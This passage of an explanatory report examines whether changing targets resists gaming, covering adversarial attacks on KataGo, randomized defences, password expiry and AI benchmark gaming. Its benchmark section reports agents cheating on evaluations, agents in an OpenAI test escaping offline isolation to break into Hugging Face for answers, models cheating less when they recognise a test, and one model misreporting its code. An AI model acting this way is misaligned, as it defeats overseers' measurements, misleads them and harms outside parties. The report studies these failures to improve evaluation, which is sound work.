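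*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and tried two more repairs. The first was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can compare distant parts directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network's reliance on small neighbourhoods might explain why KataGo misjudged large rings.

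| Repair | New opponent | Positions searched per move | Games the new opponent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | First cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 96% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to December 2023 | "Gift" adversary | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024, with the two attacks above added | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
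| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

After the first repair, all but one of these opponents used some form of the cyclic attack. The exception, the "gift" adversary, got KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

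The win rates are an imperfect measure of progress, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and KataGo is harder to beat when it searches more positions. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research group behind the study. The 56% win rate against the May 2024 version is higher than 27%, but it came from a different adversary, so it does not mean that the extra training made KataGo weaker.

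The nine-round experiment is the most direct test of repeated repair. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on, at least when it searched 256 positions per move. The final version could also beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary, which had trained against it, still won 42% of games when KataGo used a very high level of search. A designer who tested the final version only against the earlier adversaries would have thought the repairs had almost worked.

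The repairs did make KataGo harder to attack. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, counting KataGo's original training, and won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. But it won only 4% at 4,096 positions and had stopped improving. The original cyclic adversary had quickly learned to beat the unrepaired KataGo at that level. Wang and colleagues thought that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might eventually take too much computing to be practical. The later results neither confirm this nor rule it out.

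### Why the repairs did not carry over

Human players need only a short explanation to defend against the cyclic attack, and they find its different forms about equally easy to handle. The Go programs seem to have learned to recognise particular forms instead of the general idea.

KataGo's developer gives a likely reason in a comment on a forum version of *Beyond the Board*. Ring positions differ in many ways, such as the size of the ring, how solidly its stones connect, and whether the stones inside it can survive. Five features with three options each would give 243 kinds of ring position. Programs that train against themselves rarely encounter these positions, so they have many weaknesses there. An adversary that finds one or two of these weaknesses doesn't need to find others. If each of the nine rounds revealed two, KataGo would have trained on at most 18 of the 243 kinds.

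This also explains why repairing a known weakness can take much less computing than finding the rest. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for less compute-intensive ways to generate many different attacks, and using defences that update while an adversary is still learning. In their experiments, KataGo changed between rounds but stayed frozen while each new adversary trained, so the adversary always had a fixed target.

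Another approach is to train a program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of this in the fighting game Street Fighter. Programs trained this way were generally harder to exploit than one trained on its own, but human players could still beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

A more recent Go network combines convolutional and transformer layers. In 24 recorded games by the original cyclic adversary, this cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. These games are a fixed set of attacks, however, and the pure transformer network lost most of its games once an adversary had trained against it. The combined network would also need to be tested against an adversary trained to beat it.

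## When does changing the target gain nothing?

Changing a target helps only if it invalidates something the attacker has learned or would have learned. In one case from computer security, constant change does very little. Many attacks on a program depend on knowing where certain code sits in the computer's memory, so operating systems place that code at random. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) studied a version of this defence with 65,536 possible layouts.

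If the layout stays the same, an attacker can rule out each failed guess and will need about 32,768 tries on average. If the system picks a new layout after every try, failed guesses rule nothing out, so each try has a one in 65,536 chance of success and the attacker needs 65,536 tries on average. Changing the layout as often as possible therefore only doubles the work. In tests, breaking into a web server with a fixed layout took 216 seconds on average, so constant change would have raised this to about seven minutes.

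Adding more possible layouts works much better than redrawing the layout after every try. Each extra random bit doubles the number of layouts, which alone gives about as much protection as redrawing. Shacham and colleagues thought the most promising solution was to move to 64-bit computers, which have room for at least 40 random bits instead of 16. At the speed of their attack, finding the right layout would then take more than a century on average.

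This arithmetic assumes that an attacker loses almost nothing by guessing wrong. A driver who guesses wrong about a police checkpoint pays a fine, so uncertainty can deter drivers but not a program that simply tries again.

### Learning a secret piece by piece

Changing a secret helps much more when each try can reveal part of it. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, give the example of a key made of four bytes, each with 256 possible values. The key has about 4.3 billion possible values, but an attacker who can test one byte at a time needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. If the key changes before the attacker has all four bytes, the attacker must start again. The paper's assumptions imply roughly the following averages.

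| Key changes after | Average tries needed |
|---|---|
| Never | 510 |
| 100 tries | 110,000 |
| 50 tries | 930,000 |
| 25 tries | 8.5 million |
| 4 tries | 17 billion |

Changing the key every 100 tries multiplies the attacker's work by about 200, to 110,000 tries. But the attack on the web server was fast enough to make that many tries in only 12 minutes, and Evans and colleagues regard changes every 50 or 100 tries as ineffective. Some systems can change their keys faster. Evans and colleagues report that doing so every tenth of a second, enough time for only about 15 tries in the web server attack, slowed programs by 14% on average.

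The voting attack on a leaderboard also combines many small clues, so replacing the hidden labels often enough would make the contestant start again.

Changing the target, however often, does not help against an attack that does not depend on what changes. Rearranging a web server's memory, for example, does not stop malicious commands that the server passes to its database. The fish vendors in Chile got around unpredictable inspections in a similar way, by claiming that their fish was frozen, which worked whatever day the inspectors came.

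Evans and colleagues also describe a defence that needs no secret. The defender runs two copies of a program, with no memory addresses in common, and sends both the same input. An attack that relies on a particular address can work on at most one copy, so the defender detects it when the copies behave differently. Both layouts can stay fixed and public, but the defender has to run everything twice and keep the copies closely synchronised.

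### Randomness that averages out

Some image classifiers add random noise to a picture before they label it, so that an attacker cannot know exactly what the classifier will see. An attacker who knows how the defence works can run it many times and look for a change to the picture that fools the classifier on average. Averaging 100 runs reduces the effect of the noise to a tenth of its size in a single run. The altered picture will then probably fool the classifier even with noise the attacker has never seen.

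Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine defences that adjust either the model or the picture each time they classify a picture. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the three defences using randomness classified correctly.

| Defence | Original report | Retest | Same model without the defence | Increase in running time |
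|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, then removes it with a second model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
| Adjusts the picture using random transformations of it | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Adjusts the picture from a random starting point | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |

For the first defence, the retest averaged 200 runs at each step of the attack. The defence still improved an otherwise unprotected model, but some fixed models in the same study scored above 60%. For the second defence, the researchers also fixed the random choices in advance. Its score fell from 58.4% to 56.4%, so the randomness had contributed only about two points.

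All nine defences did worse than their developers had reported, and four weakened the underlying model. One defence that used no randomness saw its score fall from 51% to 4%, so randomness doesn't explain all of the inflated scores. Croce and colleagues left out defences that rely on randomness alone, so their results are better evidence about complicated defences that adapt to each picture than about random noise.

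*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested randomness more directly. The researchers made fixed versions of three randomised defences by using the same noise every time. One defence classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Its fixed and random versions were about equally robust with five or more copies, and its designers had used 100. The second defence also did about equally well in both versions.

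The third, which adds noise and then removes it, was an exception. It classified 88% of attacked pictures correctly with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83%, and using three matched the result for fresh noise. Most of the protection therefore came from removing the noise, but some variation in the noise helped against the attack tested. An attacker who knew all three patterns could look for a single picture that works against all of them.

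Randomizing a classifier can even help an attacker who can try again. Suppose a randomized classifier has a 99% chance of labelling an altered picture correctly on each attempt. An attacker who submits the same picture 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the picture gains nothing.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) reach the opposite conclusion in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proving that some randomised classifier can outperform any fixed one in their version of the contest. In their experiments, a randomised defence classified 55% of pictures correctly under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for a standard fixed defence.

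Part of the disagreement comes from how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose a designer has three classifiers, and any altered picture can fool only one of them. If the designer always uses the same one, an informed attacker always wins. If the designer picks one at random each time, a single try succeeds a third of the time, but ten tries with the same picture succeed at least once 98% of the time. A majority vote of all three is never wrong. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves more generally that a fixed vote over enough random choices, all drawn in advance, performs close to the randomised classifier. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks.

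A vote takes more computing, and in the example it fails if the attacker finds a picture that fools two classifiers at once. But if a designer has enough computing power, using several different checks together may protect better than switching between them.

### Changes that people can predict

Many organisations used to make people change their passwords every few months, so that anyone who had stolen a password would lose access. This works only if the thief can't guess the new password from the old one. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this with old accounts from the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months and banned reusing one within a year.

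The university supplied 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, without the users' names. The researchers recovered about 31,000 of them and studied 7,752 accounts for which they knew at least one password that the user had later replaced. They wrote a program that took an old password and tried small changes, such as raising a final digit by one or replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol. They trained it on other accounts to choose which changes to try first.

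A search through small changes to an earlier password found a later password in 41% of accounts, in less than three seconds on average per password found. An attacker can guess that fast only with a copy of the scrambled password or a file encrypted with it, because a login page usually blocks an account after a few wrong guesses. But a shorter list of changes found 17% of the passwords in fewer than five guesses on average. Among users who had made one such small change before, the longer search found 63%.

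Choosing a strong password did not reliably protect people. The researchers ranked accounts by the estimated strength of their passwords and divided them into fifths. The program succeeded on 54% of accounts in the weakest fifth, 22% in the next, and 40% to 44% in each of the three strongest. The researchers suggest that people who have put effort into a good password may be unwilling to make that effort again three months later.

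These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the researchers could study only accounts with at least one password they had recovered. Expiry also stopped this attack in more than half of the accounts. But it made every user do extra work, and earlier studies had found that frequent changes led people to write passwords down or choose simpler ones.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for federal agencies, has since turned against requiring regular password changes. An earlier edition of its guidelines advised organisations against the requirement, and the current one, *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, forbids it. In answers to common questions about the earlier edition, *NIST Special Publication 800-63* explains that attackers can apply the same common changes to an old password as users do. The draft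 rule that TechSpot published still requires organisations to force a change when there is evidence that someone has obtained the password.

Knowing an old password doesn't help anyone guess a new one that a computer generates at random. But if a school refreshes a mathematics exam by changing only the numbers in last year's questions, students can still prepare by memorising the steps for each question.

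### Does Goodhart's law apply only to static objectives?

The password users changed their passwords repeatedly but seldom changed their method of doing so. A more ambitious claim about changing targets has a similar problem. In an online discussion, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir argued that Goodhart's law applies only to a static objective, and that training against adaptive opponents can in principle overcome it. In his view, the opponents only have to keep producing cases that the system handles badly, which forces it to learn something general, and they don't have to keep improving the objective. He concluded that any reasonable method of supervising very capable AI systems would involve several agents, as in debate, where two AI systems argue against each other.

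The Go programs are a difficult case for this claim. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, so its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did, but it still lost to the cyclic attack. Its results against the opponents it met in training were a proxy for its results against all possible opponents. Nine rounds against a dedicated adversary did not close the gap between the two, and the theory of dynamic benchmarks does not guarantee that rounds after the third will help.

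The rule for changing a target can also be a fixed target. Suppose a school gives a mock test on all 200 topics each spring, then sets its summer exam on the ten topics with the lowest marks. The exam changes every year in response to students' weaknesses, but students who know the rule can agree to leave the questions on ten easy topics blank in the mock test and then revise only those topics.

By contrast, students gain little from knowing that a school draws its topics at random. So a rule for changing the target can be fixed and easy to learn without being easy to game. Such a rule is hard to game if people who understand all of it, including how the target will change, do best by pursuing the goal. Sudhir's argument is right about contests with this property, but a contest does not always have it just because opponents adapt.

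One reply to Sudhir was that a contest only replaces one proxy with another. Instead of gaming a written rule, the system can game the person or program that judges the contest or chooses the difficult cases. This is correct if the judge makes consistent mistakes, such as always overrating confident answers. An exam drawn at random from a bank of multiple-choice questions has a similar limit, since no draw will test whether students can write an essay.

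The reply does not prove that moving the proxy is useless. An expert's judgement may be much closer to the goal than any written rule, and so harder to game. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so there is no judge to fool. KataGo's weakness came from the choice of opponents, which is a separate problem.

Another reply was that such contests are unstable, as in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces images, a second classifies images as real or generated, and both keep learning. Without careful balancing, one side tends to dominate. Predators and prey can coexist if predators starve when they eat too many prey, but predators with other food may wipe the prey out.

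In AI training, an evaluator that becomes too strict may give every answer the same low score, which leaves the policy with nothing to learn from. If the policy improves too quickly, it can exploit each version of the evaluator before the next one arrives. A contest can also cycle, as the simulated lending rules did, and people can learn to predict the cycle if it is regular.

But targets can stabilize and still fail. The company's sales-call targets settled at a stable figure even though half of the calls were still fake.

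Keeping the evaluator ahead may also require a lot of training. In a comment on John_Maxwell's post about Goodhart's law, Charlie Steiner describes this kind of training as a nested loop. Developers have to train a whole system to give the evaluator each example of what happens when a system optimises against it, and that system needs its own training examples. He expects such methods always to lag behind the most advanced models.

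A designer can avoid an endless series of evaluators by using information about the goal from outside the contest. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train a model against a proxy, stop when it starts to over-optimise, collect fresh feedback from human experts on a few of its answers, and repeat. This procedure is also fixed, but it does not reveal how to satisfy the experts. The policy could still learn to exploit any mistake the experts make consistently.

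## Do AI benchmarks that change resist gaming?

Changing a benchmark's questions protects it against answers that have leaked into training data. It does much less to stop developers from tuning a model to the test, or AI systems from cheating on it. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and people use the score as a proxy for how well an AI system will do real work.

A benchmark score can become misleading in four ways. Test items may leak into a model's training data. A developer may submit many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Developers may tune a model to the test's format. The model itself may cheat, or detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

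### Test items in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked whether four public base models had memorised test items. A base model is a language model that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, so it tends to continue whatever text it receives. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted an item as leaked only if the model then wrote another test question that was not in its input, along with the reference answer.

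Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval (programming problems) and 80% of GSM8K (school maths problems), including a misspelling ("examble") from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
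|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. But this adjustment is harsh, because a model may have memorised a problem it could have solved anyway. If each model could have solved two-thirds of its leaked items without having seen them, ERNIE would still come first by a small margin. The check can also miss items that helped a model in training but that it can't recite word for word. The study is therefore strong evidence that items leaked, but weaker evidence of how much the leak raised scores.

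Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured that effect directly with 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an invented fact that could not be worked out from the task. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, and tested both on every task. Copies that had not seen the relevant fact were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Seeing it raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language.

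The advantage remained when Singh reworded the tasks (3 to 10 points) or restructured them (3 to 6 points), so rewording a leaked question does not remove the effect of the leak. These figures cannot be used to correct scores on real benchmarks, because they depend on the training settings and each fact appeared dozens of times in the training data.

Tests for AI agents can leak too. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent a task on a computer and checks the result with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but does not give the range of each voice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was made to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. It listed possible hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Some of these may be good guesses, since choir ranges are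 fairly standard, and the counts come from an AI judge. An earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the paper was replicating, has more convincing evidence. Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule even after a task file was changed to contradict it.

Leaks into training data helped end OpenAI's use of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks it published in August 2024 that became a standard measure of coding ability. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported the leaks and flaws in some of the tests, and recommended a different benchmark.

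### Publishing the best of many versions

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

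Luck explains only part of such gains. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. A gain of 100 points requires either much noisier scores or real differences in how much voters like the versions. Those differences may have little to do with the model that customers get. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on the Arena, while Meta's public version later entered at around 32nd.

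Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes there and had complained about its treatment, but they also used public data that others can check.

### Tuning to the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score without seeing the test items, for example by training on similar tasks. Researchers call this "benchmaxxing". One way to detect it is to change familiar tasks slightly. MaxxBench does this with 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, so benchmaxxing may not fully explain the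 drops.

Tuning can also exploit how a benchmark collects its questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on real users' requests may also make a model more useful to those users, so the gain may not all be gaming.

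Developers of AI agents can also tune the harness, the software around the model that supplies instructions and tools and controls when the agent retries or stops. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that the researchers behind one harness, SWE-agent, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model. He also compared the tables that companies published when they launched new models in September 2026. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model.

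Marie argues that differences this large must partly reflect the benchmark version, harness, budget or scoring. A company can spend weeks finding the best settings for its own new model, then compare its score with rivals' older results. Replacing the questions would not make that comparison fair.

### Cheating during the test

An agent with access to tools can look for the answer instead of solving the task. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when the agent uses information that the test designers did not mean to provide. Unlike a leak into training data, this can happen with a question that nobody has published.

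The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which ask a model to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that the details of training matter more than capability. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI used an AI monitor that may miss some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

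In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating can inflate scores by having 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and checking the record of each attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. Giving them a list of banned actions and warning them that cheating meant failure reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own systems. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from a well-known cybersecurity benchmark. The figures are not directly comparable, because NIST reviewed older data and warns that its method can miss cases.

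The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked alone and offline contacted one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers, and OpenAI (2026) had reported in its first statement that they obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) likewise describes a coordinated attack lasting several days.

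The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. So making a benchmark harder, which keeps it useful for longer, may also encourage cheating. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already found the right answers by cheating, but they had read about the public version of the test and wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check their method. OpenAI found that similar behaviour, such as searching for hidden files or test code, had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had reinforced it.

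Mistakes in a test's set-up can create more opportunities for gaming. OpenAI also reported that a configuration error gave its models internet access during tests that an outside company, Irregular, had meant to run offline. In another case, AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. AISI's security held, and no information leaked.

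The newest models seem to cheat less, at least on one test. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 private scenarios. The table gives some of its results.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
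| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A low rate of taking shortcuts could mean that a model is honest or that it recognises this kind of test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this on a task that tempts agents to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

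This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence may just have reminded the model to behave well. Even so, if a model cheats less when it believes it is taking a test, its test results will understate how much it cheats elsewhere. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, whereas Gray Swan found no difference between them. Fable 5.2 also misreported what its code did in some of these runs, so the graders' findings of cheating at first looked wrong.

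### What each kind of change achieves

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, two benchmarks that Singh cites in *LeakScale*, use recent questions and keep adding new ones. If a model's training data ends in June, testers can use only questions from July onwards to score it. LiveCodeBench's developers found that, on problems from one website, a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on those published after its release than on earlier ones, while several other models' scores hardly changed. Some models that did well on HumanEval did poorly on LiveCodeBench, so the two benchmarks ranked models differently. But once a question is included in a later model's training data, it is no longer new to that model. New questions also tend to have the same format as the old ones, so developers can still tune a model to that format.

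Forecasting tests can use events that have not happened yet, so nobody can leak the answers. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) compared eight forecasting models on one live test and three fixed tests. The models ranked in nearly the same order on all the fixed tests, with Chronos-2 first, but Chronos-2 fell to the bottom on the live test. Leaked data may not be the reason, because Chronos-2's central forecasts were accurate on the live test while its uncertainty estimates were poor. The live data may also have differed from the fixed data in other ways, which would be a distribution shift.

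Private test sets keep their questions secret. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a public test, and did not publish them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the private problems, but the most capable ones did about equally well on both sets, so their high scores on GSM8K reflected real skill at this kind of problem.

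Keeping test questions secret also has weaknesses. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the developer the questions. Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. If the tester keeps returning scores, developers can use those scores to learn about the hidden items, as in the voting attack on a Kaggle leaderboard. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents may also break into the systems where a tester stores the data.

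Generating variants takes less work than writing new items, because a person or program only has to edit existing ones. On MaxxBench, the scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell by similar amounts and Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed ahead, though two models are too few to say much about rankings. A variant is most useful if its answer differs from the original's, as when a task requires a different filename. If only the wording changes, a model that has memorised the original can still benefit, as in Singh's experiment. Developers who know how the tester makes variants can also make their own and train on them.

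Chatbot Arena ranks models by live human votes, and its users can ask anything they like. The questions therefore change constantly, which makes it hard to memorise answers. Voters' tastes change much more slowly, so a developer who learns that they prefer long or friendly answers can use that preference to win votes on any request. An experimental version of Llama 4 ranked high, but the released version did not, even though both faced live votes, so changing the questions did not prevent the developer from selecting among private versions.

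### Comparing old and new scores

When a benchmark changes, its new scores are not directly comparable with its old ones. Exam boards have the same problem every year and solve it by equating, which converts scores on one version of a test to the scale of another. If a reference model scores 60 on the old version of a benchmark and 52 on the new one, the new version seems to be 8 points harder, so another model's score of 66 on the new version corresponds to about 74 on the old one.

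This assumes that the new version is harder by the same number of points for every model and that the reference model gained nothing from gaming either version. If leaked answers had added 5 points to its score on the old version, the new version would be only 3 points harder, and 66 would correspond to 69.

Real benchmarks can violate the assumption of equal difficulty. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced version 1.1, which tested whether a model's code is good enough for a software project's maintainers to accept. The new tasks are larger, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Cognition published six models' scores on both versions.

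| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reference model, the conversion would add 9.1 points to every new score. This would give SWE-2 a score of 33.0 on the old scale, but it actually scored 50.0.

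Two reference models allow a better conversion than one, because they can show whether the gaps between models have widened. On a straight line through the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder, each point on the new version corresponds to about 0.36 points on the old one. This line predicts the old scores of GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon to within one point, but underestimates SWE-2's by about three points. SWE-2 may have been unusually well suited to the old tasks, perhaps because of tuning, or unusually weak on larger ones. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

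Exam boards often repeat some questions in two versions of an exam to compare how difficult the versions are. An AI benchmark could do the same, but the repeated questions would be a fixed target and the most likely to leak. Running old models on the new version avoids this problem, as long as developers have not withdrawn those models.

### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

According to Quanta Magazine, Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that benchmarks are most useful for ranking models, and that rankings can remain valid on new data when the scores do not. If a new test lowers every model's score by 12 points, models that scored 80 and 75 will score 68 and 63 and keep their order. The ImageNet classifiers scored lower on their new test but stayed in nearly the same order.

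*RehearsalBench* (2026) supports this view in a very different field. It tests how well AI models predict what will happen when a company makes a change, and compares their ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes. For 12 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 89% of pairs, the model that ranked higher on the benchmark was also better at forecasting real changes. But the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and the models' scores on real changes did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.07).

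Rankings are less reliable when some models have gained more from gaming than others. If ERNIE had memorised many test items and its rivals few, a harder test would affect them differently. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Hardt and two colleagues propose giving every model the same training on a benchmark's type of task before testing it. They found that rankings on different benchmarks then agreed much more closely. The extra training reduces the advantage of a developer who has already tuned a model to the test, but testers need to be able to train the model, which many companies do not allow. It also does not stop agents from cheating during the test.

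A ranking shows which model is best, but not whether that model could carry out a serious cyberattack. To answer that question for a government, testers need scores with a stable meaning, or tasks similar enough to a real attack to be informative by themselves.

Rankings also become unreliable when a test becomes too easy. If two models solve 98 and 97 of 100 tasks, the difference could easily come from luck or one faulty question. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. Testers would therefore have to keep replacing benchmarks even if nobody gamed them. Frequent replacement also gives developers less time to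 tune a model to each version and makes it less likely that a model has trained on the current questions.

By late 2026, it had become normal to replace the main benchmarks and indexes frequently. The Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, had reached version 5 by October, and Terminal-Bench had reached version 4.0. New versions are hard to design as well as to compare. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers know much better how to raise a score than how to create a meaningful test for the most capable models.

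## What does it take to run a changing proxy?

A designer who runs a changing proxy has to keep checking it against a reference measure that nobody optimises. For example, a school could interview a random sample of students each year and compare what they know with their exam marks. If marks rise but interview results do not improve, students may be gaming the exam, or the exam may have become easier. The interviews must not affect anyone's marks, or students would start preparing for them too.

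Reference measures are expensive, so designers usually have small samples. If 90 of 100 students who passed the exam also do well in the interview, the true share is probably between 84% and 96%. But if the 100 students are spread evenly across ten classes, the margin of error for each class is about 19 points, so the school could easily miss a class whose teacher drills past papers.

Checking subgroups matters because a proxy can be right overall but wrong for some people. On a video service, longer viewing may mean that new users will stay but that heavy users are tiring of the service. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) divided public data from an advertiser and a video service into 80 simulated experiments. Early signals such as visits led to the right decision about whether to launch a change in all the advertising experiments and 97% of the video ones. But they pointed the wrong way in 13% of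 user groups in the advertising data and 68% in the video data.

Both results are weaker than they look. The change helped in the long term in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video ones, so launching every change without looking at data would have worked equally well. Amudala also compared each group's early signal with the long-term result for all users, so some of the "wrong" signals may have been right for their own group. A better check would compare the proxy and the reference measure within the same group, and include changes that turned out harmful.

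### How quickly malware detectors age

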